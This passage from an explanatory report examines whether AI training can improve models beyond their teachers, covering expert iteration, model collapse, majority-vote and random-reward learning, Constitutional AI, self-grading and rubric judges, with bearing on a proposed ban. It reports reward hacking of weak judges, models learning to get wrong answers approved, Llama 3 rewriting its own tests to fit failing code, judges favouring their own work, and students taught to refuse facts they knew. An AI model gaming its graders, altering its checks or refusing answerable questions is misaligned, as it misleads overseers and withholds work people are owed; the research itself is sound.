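Training can even reduce pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It solves about 5 with one attempt at each problem and nearly all 100 with 128 attempts at each. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 problems and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

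*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, a close relative of expert iteration. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a science and maths test, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Absolute Zero*.

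The researchers found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25 very hard school maths problems that a base model had solved at least once, so the base models were not just guessing. They also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base models were already fairly likely to write. In distillation, by contrast, a student could learn new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

In 2023, by contrast, Singh and colleagues had found that after expert iteration, PaLM 2 did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried, though the gap was usually largest at one attempt. Their limit of ten solutions per problem may have helped preserve variety, but they also used different models and a different training method, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

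Later studies argue that reinforcement learning can add abilities under the right conditions. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) reported that much longer training let models solve problems their base models had failed even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training gets stuck because the model never succeeds on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. It argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can overcome this. It tests whether the trained model solves problems that the base model cannot when both get the same large number of attempts.

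*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at old ones. The model can practise simple steps on problems it already solves sometimes, then combine them in longer solutions that it could practically never produce before. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the long problem in about 21% of attempts.

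GPT-J learned addition in much this way in the *STaR* experiments, starting with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and almost none on longer ones. Without hints, it generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had not trained on.

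Whether an ability is new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would contain a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. If that counted as already having the ability, AlphaZero learned nothing new, because a program that plays at random could in principle produce any chess game. The comparisons by Yue and colleagues are much more informative because they used realistic numbers of attempts, but they covered only models of at most 32 billion weights and the training methods of early 2025.

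The difference may matter less for a ban than it does to researchers. A model that finds one correct solution in a thousand attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise that solution. If training makes the model succeed most of the time, it can do the same work where its answers can't be checked, and can complete long jobs in which every step has to go right.

### Who is the teacher?

If the teacher is the previous version of the model, the student surpasses its teacher in every successful round. The training of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, included a test for this. According to Silver and colleagues, a new version took over generating games only if it beat the best earlier version by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero's training dropped the test and updated a single network continuously, so there were no separate versions to compare.

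The surpassing test would count the first three rounds of training R-Zero's 4-billion-weight model as AI improving AI, but not the fourth, although the procedure was the same each time. If each round were compared with the original base model instead, all four would count, because the model still scored 46.5 after the last one, up from 42.6. The choice of comparison also matters for *STaR* and PaLM 2, where the researchers went back to the original model in every round and trained it on the latest version's solutions, so the model that wrote the training data was not the one being trained.

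One could also define the teacher as the previous version together with its search or repeated attempts. The Hex network only roughly matched the search it learned from. For PaLM 2, the comparison depends on how many attempts each model gets. After three rounds, the student scored 41.9% on MATH with one attempt per problem. That was better than the base model did with one attempt, but below the 44.0% it scored when the researchers took its most common answer from 64 attempts. When both got 64 attempts, the student was ahead again, at 48.8%.

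If Yue and colleagues are right, the surpassing test would also, oddly, count a round of expert iteration that only made a model more reliable at problems it could already solve, but not distillation from a stronger model that taught the student to solve problems it previously couldn't, as long as the student remained worse than its teacher.

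## Do the gains come from the model or from an outside check?

In expert iteration, a model trains only on text it wrote, so any improvement depends on how the good attempts are separated from the bad ones. *STaR* used known answers for this and *Absolute Zero* used ordinary software, while R-Zero's solver relied on its own most common answers. If lasting gains required a check from outside the model, a ban could exempt training that has one. The evidence partly supports this distinction, but some models improve for a while without an outside check, and models now write many of the checks that look external.

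### What a filter adds

Suppose the maths tutor answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. If it trains on all 1,000 answers, it mostly learns to keep answering as it already does, because nothing marks the right answers as better. A filter can raise the share of right answers in the training data.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, passing 50% of all answers | 200 | 300 | 40% |
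| Judge, passing 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 280 | 240 | 54% |
| Verifier, passing 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones | 380 | 30 | 93% |

The ratio of right to wrong answers after filtering is the original ratio times the pass rate for right answers, divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. The tutor starts with 0.67 right answers for every wrong one. The verifier multiplies this by 19, giving 12.7, and the judge multiplies it by only 1.75, giving about 1.2. The pass rate for wrong answers matters most. If the verifier passed 2.5% of them instead of 5%, the filtered set would be 96% correct, but passing every right answer would still leave it at 93%.

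Filtering by coin toss doesn't help because the toss is unrelated to whether an answer is correct. The other two filters add information about which answers are right. With an answer key, that information comes from whoever solved the problems. If the tutor grades itself, the information has to come from the tutor, so self-grading helps only if the tutor is better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

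### Recognising a good answer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f, filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average score. In the example, the gap is 14 points for the judge and 53 for the verifier. A model can improve itself if its attempts vary in quality, its grades are related to that quality, and training reproduces the quality of the selected answers. One round then improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever training loses. With the judge, if training loses 4 points, the tutor gains at least 10 points.

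Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and grade their own answers. On maths problems, the smallest models gained no accuracy from filtering their answers by these grades, with almost every method of grading. With some methods, filtering removed a steadily greater share of errors as the models got larger.

The gap also depended on the task. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but filtering added less than one percentage point, probably because recognising a correct answer requires the same factual knowledge as giving one. Small Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's share of correct solutions from 8.8% to 25.8%.

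Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of every size. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer across many attempts, perhaps because they could not identify their rare correct answers, so training made those answers even rarer.

A stronger judge increased the gap, while a stronger writer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A company's best model is therefore the hardest one to improve with judges alone. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier with at most 72 billion weights. Newer models may be much better judges of their own work.

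### Bringing out what a model already prefers

A basic result in information theory is that processing data cannot add information to it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model can still gain from its own judgement. The model may contain knowledge that does not show in its usual output. They use "sharpening" to mean training that makes a model more likely to give the answers it rates highest.

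Suppose a model starts a solution with "Let" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "Let", it is equally likely to write any of three solutions, so each has a probability of 20%. After "Since", it almost always writes the same solution, which has a probability of 38%. If the model picks the most likely token at each step, it starts with "Let" and never reaches the "Since" solution, even though that is its most likely complete solution. A developer can find that solution by sampling many and comparing their probabilities. Training the model on it then teaches the model to write it straight away.

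Huang and colleagues prove that sharpening works under certain assumptions:

- The model must write its preferred answer often enough for sampling to find it.
- The model must be able to represent the sharpened behaviour.
- For one reinforcement-learning version, the best answer must also be clearly more likely than the second best.

Even then, the proof guarantees only that the model will give the answers it scores highest. It doesn't guarantee that those answers are good, and this is a doubtful assumption because models can be confidently wrong. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, choosing the likeliest of 50 complete answers often beat choosing the likeliest token at each step, so high probability was often, but not always, a sign of quality.

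### Llama 3 and its own code

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights became much better at programming when they trained on a larger model's output. The largest version, with 405 billion weights, did not benefit from training on its own unchecked output, and sometimes got worse.

Meta then added feedback from running the code. The model wrote programming problems inspired by real code, solved them and wrote unit tests for its solutions. Ordinary software checked the code for errors and ran the tests. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but later passed. Meta produced about a million training examples this way and repeated the process over several rounds.

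Meta credits this feedback with overcoming the problem, but its account gives no scores comparing training with and without the checks, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The checks were also only partly external. People wrote the software that ran the code, but the model wrote the tests and could change them to fit its solution after a failure.

Strict filtering can also backfire. Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade other code examples for correctness and style, and kept only the examples with full marks. Test scores fell at first because the filter removed too many hard problems. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed.

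### Model collapse

Without a filter, repeated training on model-written text can make each model worse than the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this model collapse. The main cause is that rare things drop out of the data by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts, and a model writes 1,000 texts for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor doesn't learn it and can't pass it on. Over many generations, the output becomes less varied. Imperfect training and the limited capacity of each model also add errors.

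Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles and sometimes wrote text that the original model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

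Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to old data rather than replacing the old data. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it.

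They also proved a similar result for simple linear models. If the first model has error c, replacing the data gives an error of c × n after n rounds. Accumulating it gives an error of at most c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65c. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and no more than about 1.55c with accumulation.

Even with accumulation, an image model's errors rose slowly in the same study. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. The original data may not need to be written by humans, however. In the experiment with children's stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the starting dataset, and keeping that fixed dataset was enough to prevent collapse.

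Model collapse is therefore weak evidence that AI systems cannot improve one another, since developers can keep their original data and filter what they add. But avoiding collapse does not show that models can improve one another, and none of these experiments selected the better texts.

### Learning from majority votes

Some models have improved a great deal without any outside check. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded the attempts that matched it. The models practised on the test questions, but without the answers. A Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights improved from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, and from 31.1 to 54.9 on average across four tests. A Llama model of similar size improved less, from an average of 26.8 to 35.0.

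The Qwen model's majority answers also improved, from 66.4% to 85.2% correct on MATH-500. This is puzzling, because rewarding the most common answer to a question should only make that answer more common.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step uses many questions at once to change one set of weights, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Suppose a step uses 100 labels, 60 right and 40 wrong, and each pushes the weights by one unit. If the right labels all reward sound reasoning, their pushes go in the same direction and add up to 60. If the wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their pushes mostly cancel out and add up to about √40, or 6. But if all 40 wrong labels come from the same misconception, their pushes add up to 40.

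The experiments fit this account. For 82% of the questions whose majority answer was wrong, a training step on the whole batch still made correct answers more likely. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length did.

Training on true labels still produced the better model in the end, and the gap can grow much larger over longer runs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that training a small Qwen model on majority votes at first worked as well as training it on true answers. Later, the model trained on majority votes lost accuracy while its reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

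They explain the collapse as sharpening taken too far. If the majority answer has probability p, training moves it towards

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is a constant greater than 1 that depends on the training settings. If k is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84% over three full rounds, whether or not it is right. He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

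Other work from 2026 supports the warning. *Co-RL* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified case, majority voting makes the correct answer more likely if its probability is above one half and less likely if it is below. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that, in the worst cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. More samples do not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bias in the model's majority answer generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

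An outside check therefore seems to matter more for sustaining improvement than for starting it. *JURY-RL* (2026) combines the model's own votes with an outside check. The votes select an answer, which counts only if a formal proof confirms it.

### Learning from random rewards

Some models have improved even when their rewards had nothing to do with their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen maths model random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the ability must have come from something other than the rewards.

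Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a limit on how much each training step can change the model's probabilities. This limit favours whatever the model was already likely to write. The Qwen model often solved maths problems by writing code without running it, which tended to work well. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of its answers that used such code from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a similarly useful method.

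A different explanation is that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of this and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

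Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data it describes as free of overlap with Qwen's, and linked the effect of random rewards to changes in how varied a model's answers are. Some of the gains may also be smaller than they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

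These results also make it harder to tell how much a verifier contributes. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing which answers were right. Self-training experiments often use Qwen models, and experiments without a random-reward comparison may overstate the effect of the outside check.

### Should training with an outside check be exempt?

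An exemption for training that uses outside checks would favour the kind of training that seems to have the fewest limits. One group of researchers considers this kind more promising in the long run than self-grading, because a proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves. AlphaZero became stronger than any earlier chess program with only the rules of the game as its check. If a ban is meant to slow the growth of AI capabilities, this exemption could still allow the fastest way to increase them.

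A defender of the exemption could reply that people can inspect a proof checker, and that this kind of training works only for tasks with clear answers. But programming is one of those tasks and is central to AI research. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that people who expect rapid self-improvement think AI research will be among the easiest work to automate, partly because software can check code.

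It is also often unclear whether a check comes from outside. People built the proof checker Lean, but it only checks a proof against the formal statement it is given. DeepMind's AlphaProof, according to He and colleagues, trained on millions of problems that had been automatically translated into formal language. If a translation is wrong, Lean can approve a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Tests for code have a similar weakness. If a model writes a program to sort numbers and tests it only on positive ones, a program that mishandles negative numbers will pass. If such tests pass 95% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones, keeping only the programs that pass turns a set that is 40% correct into one that is 61% correct. That result is much closer to the judge's in the first example than to the verifier's.

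By 2026, models were building whole training environments, which combine tasks, the software to attempt them in and a way to score the result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Scale-SWE, in which one AI agent builds the software environment, another writes the unit tests and a third writes the problem statement. In CLI-Gym, agents deliberately break working environments to create training material. Liu and colleagues describe a coding agent that builds simulated worlds for other agents to learn in.

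The quality of these environments is hard to judge. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that each system checks them in its own way and that no standard for a correct environment applies across fields. Some systems have safeguards. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), for example, accepts an environment only after a verification step and keeps records that people can inspect.

People still do much of the work of building training environments. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the supply of human experts heavily limits the work, and that trying to scale it up too quickly would "just produce slop". The survey and McIntyre may both be right, because models can produce many environments for ordinary programming, while specialised work, such as defending models against malicious instructions, still needs experts.

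A model-written test would be hard to classify under ControlAI's 2024 plan. The test is ordinary code when it runs, but a found system wrote it. If only the running program matters, a company could avoid the ban by having a model write a grading program instead of grading the answers directly. If the author matters too, the ban could cover a large share of the training that now teaches models to program.

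A narrower exemption could apply only to checks that people wrote or reviewed before training and that no model can change. Answer keys and the rules of chess would qualify, but the tests Llama 3 wrote for itself would not. Regulators would have to trace who wrote each check, which could be very difficult when a company has thousands of environments.

They could instead measure how well the checks work. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks whose true reward they could calculate exactly, then trained models with verifiers they had made worse in seven ways. By examining a verifier's errors and running a short trial, they could predict how training would go wrong. An inspector could similarly give a company's check a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong and count how many of each it accepts. But this would measure only the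 check's accuracy, so a careful test written by a model could pass the inspection and a careless one written by a person could fail.

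## Who is teaching when an AI supplies the grades and preference labels?

When a model supplies the preference labels, as it did for the maths tutor's tone, people usually still write the principles it applies. The human share of the teaching therefore depends on how far those principles determine its labels.

### From a preference to an updated model

A reward model learns to score replies from pairs in which a rater has picked the better one. For each pair, with r as the score, the training program calculates this penalty:

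−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into the probability that the rater would make that choice. Suppose the rater preferred the maths tutor's patient reply to its brisk one, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.8. The gap of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.51. If training widens the gap to 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13.

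Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that normally follows. It uses the same penalty, but scores a reply as β × log(p_now / p_start), where p_now is the student's current probability of writing that reply, p_start is its probability before training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Lowering the penalty therefore makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

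An AI labeller replaces the person who chooses between two replies, and the rest of the process is the same as with human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a labeller that reads both replies while a program records the probabilities it gives to answering "1" and "2". Models tend to favour a reply because of its position, so the program asks again with the replies in reverse order and averages the results. If the labeller gives one reply 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7.

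Even with human raters, the scores in reinforcement learning come from a reward model trained on the raters' choices. When an AI supplies the labels, the student learns from people even less directly, because both the labeller and the reward model are AI models. Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on a labeller's choices is itself a form of distillation.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels of harmful replies. They started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They gave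 it another instruction to rewrite the reply, and it advised against hacking.

The researchers collected four revisions for each request and drew one of 16 written principles at random for each one. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revised replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique.

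In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful request, and another model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Models had also written roughly three quarters of the harmful requests.

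Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using AI labels, because the human labels came from an earlier period when workers often rewarded evasive replies. In the final test, workers were told to prefer replies that explained the objection.

Training could also go too far. Some versions became overly harsh, or included "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in their replies to most harmful requests. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

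### Human labels and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Google's PaLM 2 models. Their student was the smallest version, and their main labeller was the largest. Human evaluators compared the trained students with the student's starting version, whose replies were harmless 64% of the time.

| Source of the labels or scores | Summaries preferred to the starting version's | Helpful replies preferred to the starting version's | Harmless replies |
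|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Largest model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Model of the student's size | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Model of the student's size, scoring replies directly | 74% | 66% | Not tested |

People and the largest model taught summarising and helpfulness about equally well. In the last row, the labeller scored each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no separate reward model. For helpful replies, this labeller was the same model as the student before training, so the student improved without help from a stronger model, although people had written the grading instructions.

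The largest model agreed with human raters on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the model the same size as the student agreed on only 62.7%. People agree with one another on about 73–77% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues tested the models only on pairs where the human raters were confident, which probably made agreement easier. The smaller labeller differed from people on more than a third of these clear cases and still produced a much better student. Its random mistakes may have partly cancelled out across many labels.

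### Models that grade themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated the process with one model as both student and judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

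| Measure | Round 1 (human examples) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths problems solved | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became better at both answering and grading, although its training included no new grading examples. But the earlier human examples had improved its grading far more, raising its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-grading added only 3 points.

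The rise in wins is also hard to interpret because the answers became more than twice as long and model judges often prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions in a small blind test on 50 prompts. The method did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and they expected the gains to level off.

Researchers have since tried to fix these weaknesses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps in a solution because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in maths. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also compares its own judgments and trains on the results. According to the survey, many such methods still start from human-labelled data or use prompts and grading formats that people wrote.

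*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by rules that people chose, not by human labels or the judge's own scores. One rule prefers an answer assembled from solved subtasks to an answer written in one go. When an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked these pairs, it preferred the assembled answer 21.1% of the time in the first round and about 70–80% of the time later on. The rule mostly gave wrong labels at first and became useful once the student could solve the subtasks. Another rule was more reliable in the early rounds.

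### Grading against a written rubric

AI feedback began with choices between two replies, but as Lambert explains, developers now also use it to grade replies against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Suppose a pupil asks the maths tutor why an answer is wrong, and the rubric has four items:

- The reply finds the pupil's mistake (weight 1.0).
- It lets the pupil try the next step (0.7).
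- It offers a similar problem for practice (0.3).
- It avoids giving away the answer (0.9).

A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A reply that meets every criterion except the second scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this approach to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. In their best version, the judge read the rubric but gave a single overall mark, so it also determined how much each criterion counted. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations graded against criteria written by doctors.

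| Basis of the judge's mark in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues found that AI-written rubrics added 8.1 points without reference answers and another 3.9 points with them. A model can therefore write most of a useful rubric as well as apply it, although the researchers emphasise the value of expert guidance.

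*EvoLM* (2026) trains one model to write both the answers and the rubrics for grading them, without human-written rubrics or outside labels. A separate, unchanging judge applies the rubrics. Grading can also be very cheap. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), judging for an entire training run cost about $12. The student's average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined.

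### What judges get wrong

AI judges tend to overrate their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that ordinary software can check, such as whether a program passes a unit test. They measured how often a judge passed work that had failed, then divided the rate for its own work by the rate for unrelated models' work. A judge that passed 20% of its own failed work and 1% of unrelated models' failed work would have a ratio of 20.

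GPT-5's ratio on the programming tests was about 20, while most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2, and a few showed no bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so its ratio compares small numbers of errors. Favouritism may not be the only cause, since a model that misses a bug while writing a program could easily miss it again while grading. On HealthBench, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points.

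The obvious remedies do not eliminate judges' bias toward their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. The bias persisted in seven of eight judges when they had no rubric, and revealing which model wrote each answer changed it by only about 8%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

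Judges are also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers about images. Adding such an explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which they rejected it by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points on average. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10% when the added text gave no support for the answer. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead became more likely to reject wrong answers when an explanation was added. In maths, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language often raised the scores that all 14 tested judges gave to wrong solutions.

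Such errors matter more in training than in a single test, because training rewards the student for finding them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained students with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked its verdicts with three much stronger models. Early in training on medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. Often the weak judge had passed a reply that met only part of a criterion.

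With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But a stronger judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Strong models rated the trained student higher than the untrained one when they graded with the rubric, but lower when they graded without it. The trained student's replies covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise.

This makes the HealthBench results of Gunjal and colleagues less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the main tests. But their student models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, where the judge's biases affect scores much less.

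### Who decides what the principles leave open?

One view is that this is still human teaching, because people write the principles and the model applies them to far more cases than people could review. Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog commentary, points out that companies already train crowdworkers in which responses they want, so human raters were applying someone else's rules too. Bai and colleagues, whose purpose was to make the assistant safer, add that anyone can read 16 principles, but tens of thousands of labels are too many to read and understand as a whole.

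The wording of the instructions makes a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues tried a different grading instruction with their initial model, its agreement with human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a small Qwen model judged its own answers to arithmetic puzzles under four different instructions. Under three of them, the model learned to get wrong answers approved. Under the fourth, which was the most explicit, it improved about as much as it did with an automatic checker.

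The opposing view is that a short list of principles cannot settle most cases, so the model has to. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion". A labeller needs it when principles conflict or when none of them favours either reply. For example, if the tutor's principles include answering the pupil's question and letting the pupil try the next step, they conflict when a pupil asks for the next step. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that a large share of preference data involves conflict or indifference, so the principles a company publishes can differ from those its training enforces.

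In Constitutional AI, the labeller sees one randomly drawn principle at a time, so it never has to weigh conflicting principles against each other, and the reward model learns a blend of the resulting labels. But the labeller still decides what a wise or polite person would say. Human raters have the same latitude, but AI labelling concentrates it, because one model's habits can affect every label, while a large group of raters has more varied habits.

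*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows how far such a habit can spread. The researchers trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the student refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never practised. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten most of them.

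Those twelve verdicts were enough to cause the problem. When the researchers changed only those verdicts by hand, at a less strict setting, the refusal rate was 5% if the grader accepted all twelve and 90% if it rejected them all. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the doubt. A preference for long answers also spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

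In these experiments, the judge taught the student a great deal about when to answer but very few facts. Even when the judge had the correct answers, training improved only about one in a hundred of the student's answers to new questions. Rewarding the student for agreeing with its own most common answer worked about as well as using the answer key. These were short training runs on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and results may differ on reasoning tasks.

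The evidence favours the first view when people write specific criteria and check how the judge applies them, and the second when a model also writes the criteria or the principles are as broad as "polite". The same procedure can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to solve harder problems, so the purpose of the training does not determine which view is right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, which would make models more capable as well as better behaved. A bill that covers AI feedback would therefore cover both uses unless its text distinguished between them.

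### Surpassing a teacher that only grades

A judge can grade work that it could not have produced. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a small Qwen model's solutions to integration problems from a university contest. GPT-4o itself solved 42% of the problems, while the Qwen model solved 50% before training and 67% afterwards. GPT-4o could still judge the solutions because an integral is easier to check than to find, as differentiating a correct answer gives back the original expression. The contest's qualifying exam has only 20 problems, so the gain is about three or four problems.

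The student could already solve more integrals than the judge before training began, so comparing their scores doesn't show what the judge contributed. The 17-point improvement is a better measure. The comparison makes even less sense when the judge is a reward model, which only produces scores and cannot write a solution.

One could instead compare the student with the model that supplied the labels for the reward model. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, one student learned helpfulness from its own starting version and surpassed it, with people preferring the student's replies 66% of the time. Another student learned from the largest PaLM 2 model and probably did not surpass that much larger teacher, yet people preferred its replies to the same starting version's 63% of the time. A test of whether the student surpasses its teacher would therefore give different results for two nearly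 equal improvements.

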